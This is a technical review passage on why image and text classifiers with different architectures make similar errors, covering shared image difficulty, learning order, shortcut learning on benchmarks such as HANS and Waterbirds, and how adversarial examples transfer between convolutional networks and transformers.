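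### Agreement that comes from the test images

Models in these comparisons share test images as well as training data, and either could make them agree. An object may be too small or blurred for any model to recognize. In Mania and colleagues' comparison, all 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. About 6% of ImageNet labels are plainly wrong, according to the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues. A model that correctly names the object in such an image is marked wrong, so accurate models will share that "error" whatever their training data.

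The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images provides a partial check on whether the test images alone produce the agreement, because its training data changed while the test images stayed the same. If they do, its κ with the ordinary ResNet-50 should be close to VGG-16's. On edge images it was 0.10, compared with 0.68 for VGG-16, which suggests that training data matters a great deal there, even allowing for differences in accuracy. On silhouettes it was 0.67, compared with 0.71 for VGG-16, so the agreement there may come from the silhouettes themselves, some of which are hard for anyone to recognize, or from the object shapes that both training sets contain. Telling these explanations apart requires an estimate of how difficult each image is for models in general.

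## How far shared image difficulty explains the agreement

Images that nearly every model gets right, or nearly every model gets wrong, raise κ even between models that have nothing else in common. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) investigated how much of the agreement among ImageNet classifiers comes from such images.

They first trained variants of the convolutional network ResNet-18, changing one factor at a time: the architecture, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights), the random seed, the order of the training images, or the random variation in the graphics processor's arithmetic. κ stayed near 0.7 whichever factor they changed, so a new architecture made about as little difference as repeating the same training on the same hardware.

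This result could mean that architecture has almost no influence on which images a network gets wrong. It could also mean that most test images are so easy or so hard that models all get them right or all get them wrong.

### Trivial and impossible images

The same researchers then compared eleven very different models on ImageNet's validation images, which are labeled photographs kept out of training. They called an image trivial if all of the models, or all but one, classified it correctly, and impossible if all or all but one got it wrong. 46.0% of the images were trivial and 11.5% were impossible. On the remaining 42.5%, at least two models were right and at least two were wrong.

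These shares are enough to produce a high κ. Suppose that two models are right on every trivial image and wrong on every impossible one, and that a separate coin flip decides whether each model gets a contested image right. Each model is then right on 46.0% + 21.25% = 67.25% of all images. The models match on every trivial and impossible image and on half of the contested ones, or 78.75% in total. The overlap expected from their accuracies is 0.6725² + 0.3275² = 0.5595, so

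κ = (0.7875 − 0.5595) / (1 − 0.5595) ≈ 0.52.

These two models behave independently wherever they can differ, yet their κ is not far below the 0.60 between ResNet-50 and a transformer on ordinary photographs.

A more general formula covers images of intermediate difficulty. Let p be the probability that a model gets a particular image right. If two models share these probabilities but are otherwise independent, then

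κ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄)),

where p̄ is the average of p over all images and Var(p) is its variance. The denominator is the largest variance possible at that average accuracy, which occurs when every image is either certain to succeed or certain to fail. For independent models, κ therefore measures only how unevenly difficulty is spread over the test set.

Among the ResNet-18 variants, 48.2% of images were trivial, 14.3% impossible and 37.5% contested. If a coin flip decided whether each variant classified a contested image correctly, κ between two variants would be 0.58. To reach the observed 0.7, two variants need to be both right or both wrong on about 65% of the contested images, instead of 50%. So most of the observed κ comes from the trivial and impossible images, on which nearly all the variants agreed.

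The number of contested images depends on which models are compared. Adding models can reduce but never increase the number of images on which all models agree. The 66 classifiers that Mania and colleagues compared disagreed on about two thirds of the images. An image that was impossible for the eleven models of 2021 may also be easy for a newer one.

### What happens without the extremes

When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, consistency between models often fell toward zero. They concluded that those images mask real differences between models. Removing images on which models agree lowers κ by construction, but the researchers considered this objection and stood by their conclusion.

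Counting pairs of models gives the size of the built-in effect. An image is contested only if at least two of the eleven models disagree with the rest. Eleven models form 55 pairs, and the most uneven split allowed, two against nine, makes 18 of them disagree, so at most 37 pairs (67%) can agree on any contested image. If each model is right on about half of the contested images, the average κ cannot exceed about 0.35.

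The same limit would apply to eleven copies of one network trained with different seeds, so a low average κ on contested images is no evidence that architecture matters. Individual pairs can still have a κ anywhere up to 1, so a more informative test is whether two copies of one architecture agree more on these images than two different architectures do. Ideally, the contested images would be identified using one group of models and κ measured on another.

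We can roughly apply this test to the earlier figures for ResNet-50. Two copies with different seeds differed in correctness on 8.5% of all images, while ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 differed on 14.7%. Suppose 42.5% of images are contested for these models too, and all of their differences fall on those images. The two copies then differ on 20% of the contested images, and ResNet-50 and the transformer on 35%. Independent models with an overall accuracy of 76% would differ on about 41% of them. This gives a κ on the contested images of about 0.5 for the two copies and 0.2 for ResNet-50 and the transformer, compared with 0.76 and 0.60 on all images.

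If those assumptions are roughly right, the easy and impossible images do hide a substantial effect of architecture. The comparison of ResNet-18 variants found no such effect, possibly because a transformer differs more from a ResNet than those variants do from one another.

### What makes an image hard

Meding and colleagues hold that the models' inductive biases differ and that the very easy and very hard images hide this. Alternatively, models may learn from their data which images are easy and which are hard. A photograph may be trivial because the training set contains many like it, or impossible because the training set leads every model to expect a label other than the assigned one. In that case, the agreement on these images is itself convergence produced by the data, and removing them discards part of what Betker described.

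Which images to count also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone studying the effect of architecture has good reason to focus on contested images, but anyone who wants a second model to catch the first one's errors also has to count the impossible images, because the second model will miss those whatever the cause.

Wrong labels account for some of the impossible images. Images that models fail on are more likely to be mislabeled, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports for vision benchmarks. But even if the roughly 6% of images with plainly wrong labels were all in the impossible group, they would make up only about half of it.

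Ambiguous categories have a similar effect. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) ranked classes by how often ResNet-50 and EffVit misclassified their images. Both models had otter and girl among their five hardest classes, and motorcycle, road and sunflower among their five easiest. Several of the hard classes, such as man, boy and girl, have labels that the study describes as ambiguous. This difficulty comes from how people divided the images into classes, so it affects every model trained on those labels.

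In an experiment by Meding and colleagues, people guessed with 81% accuracy whether images were trivial or impossible for neural networks. This suggests that difficulty has visible causes, such as a small or partly hidden object. But people also know what a typical dog or teapot looks like, so they may be recognizing images that are unusual for their class, which are likely to be rare in the training data too. The match with human perception is also incomplete. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) found that how consistently different models represent an image internally is more closely related to its difficulty for models than to how people perceive it.

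Setting difficulty in advance avoids defining it by the models' own failures. *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) used generated images graded as easy, medium or hard on attributes such as color, texture and viewpoint. Accuracy fell at each harder level for every model tested, including convolutional networks and transformers. This shows that some visual conditions are hard for both types of architecture, though two models with the same drop in accuracy may still fail on different images.

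Shared failures can also be very common on medical images. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 close-up skin images that every model in the study misclassified. If all images had been equally likely to be misclassified, between 0 and 3 would have been expected. The test rules out equal difficulty but cannot identify the cause. The study lists the images themselves, biases from training, and shared data and architectures as possible causes.

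### The order in which networks learn

Networks also learn images in a similar order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, 22 of AlexNet and 6 of DenseNet on ImageNet. After each epoch, or full pass through the training data, they recorded the share of each architecture's copies that classified each image correctly. Averaging this share over all epochs gives a score that is high for images the architecture learns early.

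The scores of two separate groups of ResNet-50 copies had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, even though AlexNet's error rate of 45% was almost twice ResNet-50's 24%. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could classify, then learned others. These correlations are between averages over many copies. Averaging removes much of the random variation between seeds, so two individual networks would agree less.

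The split into trivial and impossible images appears early in training. After a few epochs, nearly all copies of an architecture were wrong on most images and right on the same small number. As training continued, images moved from the group that nearly all copies got wrong to the group that nearly all got right. If the copies had learned independently, about the same share of them would have been right on every image.

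*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) found a similar regularity by counting forgetting events, in which a network misclassifies a training image it had previously classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, the counts from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.89. About 31% of the training images were never forgotten in any of five runs of ResNet-18. Counting forgetting events in a much smaller convolutional network identified many of the same images. A wider ResNet trained without the 30% of images that ResNet-18 forgot least lost almost no accuracy.

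All of those architectures are convolutional. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, also included a fully connected network, which has no built-in preference for local patterns. They measured how many layers a network needs to reach its answer for each image. After each layer, a simple classifier predicts the image's class from the 30 training images with the most similar activations. The image's prediction depth is the first layer where this prediction and all later ones match the network's final answer.

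The networks tended to learn images with greater prediction depth later in training, and their answers on these images were less accurate and varied more between runs. Prediction depth was correlated across all three architectures, but more strongly between the two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, than between VGG-16 and the fully connected network. Image difficulty is therefore partly shared even across quite different networks, and more so between architectures with similar inductive biases.

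### How training data and learning method affect difficulty

Changing the training data can make the same image harder to learn. When Toneva and colleagues replaced the labels of 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, networks forgot those images far more often than they had with the original labels. The new labels changed how each image related to the rest of the data but left its pixels the same. Hacohen and colleagues also found that an example can be easy in one dataset and hard in another.

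Baldock and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, in which copies of a network confidently and consistently mistake birds flying against a blue background for airplanes. The same birds would presumably be easier to classify if the training data contained no airplanes. This supports the view that part of an image's difficulty comes from the training data, and it explains why models can not only fail on the same images but also give the same wrong answers.

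In *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021) trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, from the small LeNet5 to DenseNet121. Agreement on which images were learned first was about as high across the four architectures as among copies of a single one. Across several datasets, this agreement was related to image statistics such as the number of distinct regions and the strength of edges.

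When every label was random, Pliushch and colleagues still found agreement and took this as evidence that the structure of the images is responsible, but Hacohen and colleagues found that copies of a network memorized the images in different orders. The two groups measured agreement differently. Pliushch and colleagues mainly compared it with the minimum that the networks' accuracies allow, which is easier to exceed than the agreement expected by chance.

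Hacohen and colleagues also showed that the data alone do not determine the order in which images are learned. They trained AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, on CIFAR-10. The correlation between its learning order and that of a convolutional network was only 0.35. When AdaBoost used features from a trained neural network instead of raw pixels, its accuracy rose considerably, but the correlation fell to 0.05. Even copies of one neural network had no common order on some artificial datasets, such as points drawn from two overlapping clusters. A shared order therefore seems to require both natural data and learners with similar inductive biases, which neural networks apparently share despite their different architectures.

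### Differences in difficulty between architectures

Averages over a dataset can hide images that are harder for one architecture than for another. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, looked for such images by training ResNet and VGG networks of different widths and depths at least 20 times each on CIFAR-10. They tested whether each training image's difficulty differed between two designs by more than the variation between runs would explain.

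Only a minority of images had a difficulty that was independent of the model. Switching between ResNet and VGG affected difficulty more than changing a network's depth. For most difficulty measures, the scores of eight model-sensitive images were enough to distinguish every VGG-16 from every ResNet-20 in a new set of runs. Using the scores of the eight least sensitive images was no better than guessing.

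The sensitive images were visibly harder than the insensitive ones, as expected if easy images hide differences between architectures. With so many runs, however, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The study also found that a single factor explained about 85% of the variation among difficulty measures. This means that different ways of measuring difficulty largely agree, but it doesn't mean that architectures do.

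In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a transformer (DeiT-Small), both pretrained on ImageNet, on retinal scans and on photographs of 200 bird species. They estimated how readily each network forgot each training image, then compared the resulting rankings from ten runs of each architecture.

| Rank correlation between runs | Retinal scans | Birds |
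|---|---|---|
| Two runs of ResNet-18 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Two runs of DeiT-Small | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| One run of each | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The two architectures agreed less with each other than with copies of themselves, but still more than expected by chance. The overlap between the 10% of images that each forgot most readily was 5.6 times the chance level for retinal scans and 2.7 times for birds.

Random variation between runs lowers all of these correlations. A standard correction divides the correlation between two architectures by the geometric mean of the correlations within each. The result estimates how well the rankings would match if averaged over very many runs, and it is about 0.59 for retinal scans and 0.48 for birds. Both values are well below the 0.87 to 0.97 that Hacohen and colleagues found between convolutional networks, though the measures and datasets also differ.

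Architecture may not account for the whole gap. The transformer trained for fewer epochs, but the gap remained when Daga and Ramu compared the two architectures at the same number of epochs. On the bird photographs, they also used different batch sizes. Because all runs of an architecture started from the same pretrained weights, they had more in common than networks trained from scratch would. Comparing several separately pretrained copies of each architecture would show how much of the gap comes from those starting weights.

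## Whether different architectures learn the same shortcuts

Models may make the same errors because they learn the same shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended task. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that this is why networks trained on ImageNet make such similar errors. Testing this idea requires inputs where the cue and the right answer conflict, because a model that uses the shortcut can score as well on ordinary test data as one that doesn't.

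The Waterbirds dataset was built to test whether models use the background as a shortcut. Its images show birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A model that uses only the background classifies 95% of these images correctly but gets every image where bird and background don't match wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the combination of bird type and background where it does worst.

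The training loss favors recognizing the bird over using the background alone. If the two types of bird are equally common, a model that uses only the background does best by giving the matching type a probability of 0.95, which leaves an average loss of 0.20. A model can bring the loss close to zero either by recognizing the bird or by using the background and memorizing the exceptions, of which there are only about 240 among the 4,795 training images. Since both solutions fit the training data about equally well, which one a model learns depends on its inductive bias, and architectures could differ.

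Shortcuts also arise by accident. Many horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a dataset used for image recognition contests, carried a copyright watermark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), organizers and participants overlooked the watermark for years. Researchers call models that rely on such cues "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

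### Word matching in language models

Early evidence that very different models share a shortcut came from reading comprehension. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested sixteen published models on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They gave each paragraph an extra sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", the extra sentence might be about Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881. The models' average F1 score, which measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

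For that result, the researchers tried up to five sentences on each model and kept the most damaging. Even when they added one of the sentences at random, the models' average score was only 46.6, while people's score fell from 92.6 to just 89.2. In the four models they studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence. Sentences chosen to mislead one of these models also misled the others more than randomly chosen ones did. Even the score of a logistic regression, a much simpler method than a neural network, fell from 50.4 to 23.2.

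Retraining one model on paragraphs with added sentences raised its score on them from 34.8 to 70.4. But it scored only 39.2 when the researchers moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the false answers. The model seemed to have learned a new shortcut from the new data, which was to ignore the last sentence. The original weakness appeared again in *Power in Numbers* (2024), which reviewed 100 errors by a model trained without added sentences and attributed 96 of them to the added sentence.

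McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, traced a similar shortcut to the training data. Their models had to decide whether one sentence implies another. In the training set, MNLI, they found examples where the second sentence uses only words from the first. The first sentence implies the second in 2,158 of these examples and does not in 261, so a model could learn to answer "yes" whenever the words overlap. The researchers built a test, HANS, in which this rule gives the wrong answer for half of the examples. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

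They trained four models of different design on MNLI:

- DA matches words between the sentences and has no information about word order.
- ESIM is a recurrent network.
- SPINN combines words into phrases according to a grammatical parse.
- BERT is a transformer pretrained on a large amount of other text.

All four models were right less than 10% of the time in most cases on the examples that break the rule, though guessing would give 50%. The researchers then added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training set, increasing its size by about 8%. After retraining, the models did very well on HANS, except that DA still failed where the answer depended on word order. Whether a model used the shortcut therefore depended on its training data, unless its architecture lacked the information needed to do without it. Some of the improvement may be specific to the sentence patterns in HANS.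 When the researchers withheld some patterns from training, BERT did well on some of them but got 0% on others.

### Copies of one model that differ in their use of a shortcut

These comparisons used a single trained copy of each model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured how much copies of the same model vary by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On ordinary test data, the copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of them gave the same label to 93.1% of examples. On examples that break the word-overlap rule, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, and on examples where the second sentence only swapped subject and object, from 0% to 66%.

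*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that divided these copies into a group that used syntax and a group that treated a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. The two groups lie in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of good weights separated by worse ones. One architecture trained on one dataset could therefore learn either the shortcut or the better rule, depending on the random seed.

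The table compares this variation with the differences between architectures. It shows accuracy on three types of HANS example that break the rule, averaged from the two studies' detailed results. In the "continuous stretch" examples, the second sentence repeats adjacent words of the first, as when "The doctor near the actor danced" is followed by "The actor danced". In the "complete clause" examples, it repeats a whole clause, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

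| Model | Same words, rearranged | Continuous stretch | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| ESIM | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| BERT, original run | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| BERT, range over 100 runs | 5–55% | 1–14% | 3–24% |

McCoy and colleagues suggested that SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on the last two types because it uses grammatical structure. That may be right, but SPINN's advantage is smaller than the differences between copies of BERT. On rearranged words, even the worst copy of BERT did better than the other three models. BERT's pretraining could explain this, since the others learned only from MNLI.

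### Texture and shape

Texture is the best-known candidate for a shared shortcut in vision. Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classify cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin, mostly by texture, whereas people classify them by shape.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) investigated whether the preference for texture comes from the architecture in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They first trained two convolutional networks on images with conflicting cues, such as large letters composed of small ones. The networks learned to name the large letter, the "shape", at least as accurately as the small ones, so the architecture does not prevent them from using shape.

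They then compared the shape bias of networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Shape bias is the share of images a network classifies by shape, out of those it classifies correctly by either shape or texture.

| Change | Shape bias before | Shape bias after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: convolution replaced by local attention | 23.2% | 20.2% |
| VGG16 replaced by AlexNet | 11.2% | 28.2% |
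| ResNet-50: random crops replaced by central crops | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| ResNet-50: random noise added to half the training images | 19.5% | 30.7% |
| ResNet-50: color changes, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training | 19.5% | 62.2% |

Architecture had some effect, but all the architectures still relied more on texture than on shape when trained in the usual way. Changing the training images had a larger effect and eventually made the networks rely more on shape, although accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. The usual random crops can be as small as 8% of an image, which often removes an object's outline but leaves its texture. Cropping and similar changes are part of the training recipe, so two networks trained on "the same data" can receive quite different images.

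According to recent studies, cue-conflict images may not measure texture preference properly. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network recognizing 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one recognizing 80% and 20%. They also show that many of the images are hard even for people to recognize. The first objection matters less for the largest change in the table, where the share of all images the network classified by shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3% and the share it classified by texture fell from 48.4% to 23.3%.

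Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time instead of using images with conflicting cues. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept only 28% when the researchers cut images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled images. The researchers conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape.

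The two studies disagree about which cue the networks use, but both find that this depends strongly on training. With a modern training recipe, the same ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on shuffled images, while ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional design, kept 65%. Architecture may still matter, because Burgert and colleagues found that MobileNet, EfficientNet and ConvMixer models remained heavily dependent on local shape. However, their study used mostly pretrained models, so the training recipes differed too.

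### Backgrounds and pretraining data

How transformers compare with convolutional networks in their reliance on backgrounds depends on their pretraining. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned both on Waterbirds. Some of the models had been pretrained on ordinary ImageNet (ImageNet-1k) and others on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times as large. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a transformer and a convolutional network of similar size.

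| Pretraining data | Transformer (22 million weights) | Convolutional network (24 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet-1k | 46.7% | 63.5% |

The transformer relied less on the background after pretraining on the larger dataset and more after pretraining on the smaller one. Using only one of these datasets would have led to a confident conclusion about architecture that the other contradicted. Pretraining data may not explain the whole reversal, because the transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k were also trained with different random changes to the images.

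Both models pretrained on ImageNet-21k classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including the exceptions, so their difference of 10 percentage points on new images does not come from failing to fit the training data. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to generalizing better from the exceptions. In their explanation, pretraining gives a model features of birds that it can apply to the few training images where the background is misleading. Without such features, memorizing those images is easier than generalizing from them.

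Changes within one type of architecture also matter. When the same researchers restricted a transformer's attention to nearby parts of the image, it became much less robust to misleading cues. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) modified the attention mechanism to concentrate more on the main object, with almost no increase in model size. The modified transformer was more accurate than the standard one on both types of bird when the background was misleading. These comparisons isolate the effect of architecture better than comparing transformers with convolutional networks does.

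### Planted shortcuts in identical training data

Two recent studies each planted a shortcut in a dataset and trained small networks of different types on it from scratch. The studies rank the architectures differently.

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a small white square to every training image in four standard datasets, at a position that indicated the class. Transformers, convolutional networks and fully connected networks all had nearly perfect accuracy on test images with the square and did much worse without it. The transformers lost the most accuracy, the fully connected networks less, and the convolutional networks least. All three types relied on the shortcut more when trained with a higher learning rate, so a fair ranking depends on how well the researchers matched the training settings.

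Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) used texture as the shortcut in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. In their first experiment, the networks had to name one of four shapes, and the texture usually predicted the correct answer. When shape and texture matched, a small convolutional network was 89% accurate and a small transformer was 100% accurate. When shape and texture conflicted, their accuracy fell to 6% and 4%, and they chose the answer suggested by the texture 88% and 94% of the time.

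The two types differed more at reading handwritten digits drawn with textured strokes. The researchers pretrained each network with a texture that matched the digit in either 25% or 100% of images, then trained it further on images where texture was a useful cue. This table shows accuracy on digits with conflicting textures.

| Texture matches the digit in pretraining | Small convolutional network | Small attention network |
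|---|---|---|
| 25% of images | 63% | 95% |
| All images | 3% | 48% |

Both networks depended more on the texture when it was more reliable, but the attention network stayed much more accurate, which reverses the ranking with the white square. A plausible reason is that convolutional filters pick up a repeated texture more easily than an absolute position, whereas a vision transformer is explicitly given the position of each image patch. If so, neither architecture is more prone to shortcuts in general. But both studies used very small networks, and the texture results for shapes show that the attention network's advantage is not consistent.

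Networks with quite different early training can end up behaving the same way after enough training on a perfectly reliable cue. Park and colleagues first trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with textures of varying reliability, then trained them for 48 epochs in which texture was a strong shortcut. By the end, the networks followed the texture on every image where it conflicted with the photograph, regardless of their early training.

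The choice of validation images, which researchers use to decide when to stop training, can also make architectures look different. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2025) looked for high confidence in the intermediate layers of two convolutional networks, as a sign of shortcut use. This sign was weaker in DenseNet-121 than in ResNet-18 when the shortcut was equally common in both classes of validation images. It became much stronger in DenseNet-121 when the validation images contained the same shortcut as the training images. The researchers suspect that training with the balanced images stopped before the network came to depend on the shortcut.

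The evidence for state-space models is less direct. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trained a Mamba model and a transformer of equal size on a comparison task. Both did well on familiar types of problem, but only the transformer succeeded on out-of-distribution problems, where Mamba's accuracy stayed near zero. Mamba must have learned a rule that works only within the training distribution. The training data contained no deliberately planted cue, so the experiment cannot identify that rule or show whether a transformer would adopt it under other conditions.

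### Which shortcuts all architectures adopt

Whether a network uses a cue depends only partly on how well the cue predicts the label. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The networks tended to use simple cues such as color. The researchers argue that far more settings of the weights produce a rule based on a simple cue than a rule based on a complex one, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule.

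*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) defines a cue's availability as how easily a network can extract it, and finds that networks may prefer an available cue to a more predictive one. It also proves that this bias is inevitable in a simple nonlinear network with one hidden layer but absent in a linear one. Availability therefore depends on the network as well as the image. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes a network's output on others. A cue is highly available if it matches the patterns that, according to the kernel, the network will learn fastest. Because the kernel is computed from a particular network, the same cue can be more available to one architecture than to another.

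Some cues are available to nearly all architectures. Park and colleagues took ten ways of representing images, including pretrained convolutional networks, pretrained transformers and raw pixels. They kept each representation fixed and trained a simple classifier on it to recognize textured digits. When texture matched the digit in 75% of training images, the classifiers followed texture on an average of 31% of test images where the two conflicted. When it matched in every training image, the average rose to 97.5%, which leaves little room for exceptions among the ten.

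Cues also compete for influence on a model's predictions. *MiMu* (2025) found that the transformers it tested relied strongly on backgrounds and weakly on watermarks. When both cues were present, performance fell between the levels for each cue alone. So a watermark that one model depends on may have little influence on another model that has learned a stronger cue from the same images.

Different architectures are likely to share a shortcut if it is simple, easy for all of them to extract, and predicts the correct label for nearly every training example. Overlapping words in MNLI and texture in the four-shape experiment nearly meet these conditions. Architectures are less likely to share a shortcut when the cue suits one of them better, as position and local texture may, or when the training data contains enough exceptions for a well-pretrained model to learn the intended rule. When the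 shortcut and the intended rule fit the training data about equally well, even copies of one network can differ, as the 100 copies of BERT did.

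## Inputs built to fool or separate models

To test whether networks share a shortcut, researchers first have to guess which cue the networks rely on. They can avoid guessing by using optimization, in which a program starts from a photograph or random noise and adjusts the pixels until one or more networks respond in a chosen way.

Optimized inputs are a stricter test of whether networks behave alike than natural inputs are, because they can lie far from the training data, where the data don't determine how a network behaves. But a search through thousands of pixel values may find disagreement between almost any two networks, including copies that differ only in their random seed.

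### Why adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration, usually too small for people to notice, that makes a network misclassify it. For instance, the network might label an altered photograph of a cat as a dog. An adversarial example made for one network often fools others too, and this can happen even when the networks have different architectures and separately collected training sets.

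In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute the transfer of errors between networks to the data rather than to accidents in one network's weights. Images contain patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see, and a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Ordinary training favors any predictive pattern, visible or not, so different networks are likely to learn many of the same ones.

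They define a feature f as a function that gives each image x a number, scaled to average zero over the dataset. With two classes, the label y is +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning its sign tends to match y. It is robust if this average stays positive even after the most damaging small change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful, but its average does not stay positive under such changes.

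To show that networks can learn from non-robust features alone, the researchers slightly altered each training image until a ResNet-50 assigned it to a different class, chosen in advance. They then relabeled the image as that class, so nearly all of the new labels would look wrong to a person. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. One of the two datasets, Restricted ImageNet, sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and fish.

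| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class always the next one in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The last row is the stricter test because the visible features in its training images match the wrong class. Every cat in that training set is labeled "deer", so a network that learned what cats look like would label the test cats "deer" too. Instead, the network trained on CIFAR-10 chose the correct class 43.7% of the time and the next class only 16.2%.

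The result reversed when the researchers used an adversarially trained network, which had learned to classify altered images correctly, to make the alterations. A new network trained on those images chose the correct class 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5%. The patterns that carried over to ordinary photographs therefore came from the first network's non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the altered images with next-class labels. The better an architecture trained this way did on ordinary test images, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. Shared features would produce this relationship, but the experiment covered only five architectures and predates vision transformers.

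Another of their experiments points to the data. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images classified 48.2% of test images correctly under small adversarial changes, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the originals. The researchers got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the network used to rebuild the images.

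Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and cannot be used to train a network to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions how strange non-robust features are, arguing that they rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. Either way, networks can share features that people do not notice.

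### Weaker transfer between convolutional networks and transformers

If transfer reflects shared features, convolutional networks and transformers seem to share fewer features than models of the same type do. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) compared vision transformers, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models, which are ResNet-like networks pretrained on larger datasets. Examples made to fool one model generally fooled others of its type but not models of the other two.

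Attention alone cannot explain this, because transfer was also low between the Big Transfer models and the ResNets, which are both convolutional. Differences in pretraining may contribute. Transfer was sometimes low even within a type, with rates on ImageNet of only 28% and 24.9% between two Big Transfer models of different sizes.

Newer measurements show a similar gap. The method in *NAT* (2025) had an average success rate of 84.0% on 16 convolutional networks, 53.6% on 18 hybrids of convolution and attention, and 25.0% on seven transformers. An earlier method, tested for comparison, reached 64.8% on the convolutional networks and 18.9% on the transformers, so the gap is not specific to one technique.

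How well adversarial examples transfer between transformers also depends on the models' designs. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023), examples transferred better between ViT and DeiT, which have similar designs, than from either to Swin, which applies attention within shifting windows. Patch size, the size of the squares a transformer cuts an image into, affected transfer more than model size did. Examples transferred extremely well between transformers with the same patch size.

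Adversarial examples can also transfer better in one direction than the other. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that examples made with transformers fooled convolutional networks more often than the reverse. It suggests that the alterations mainly affect local details, to which transformers are less sensitive. If so, the transfer rate depends partly on how easily the second network is fooled, as well as on the features the two networks share.

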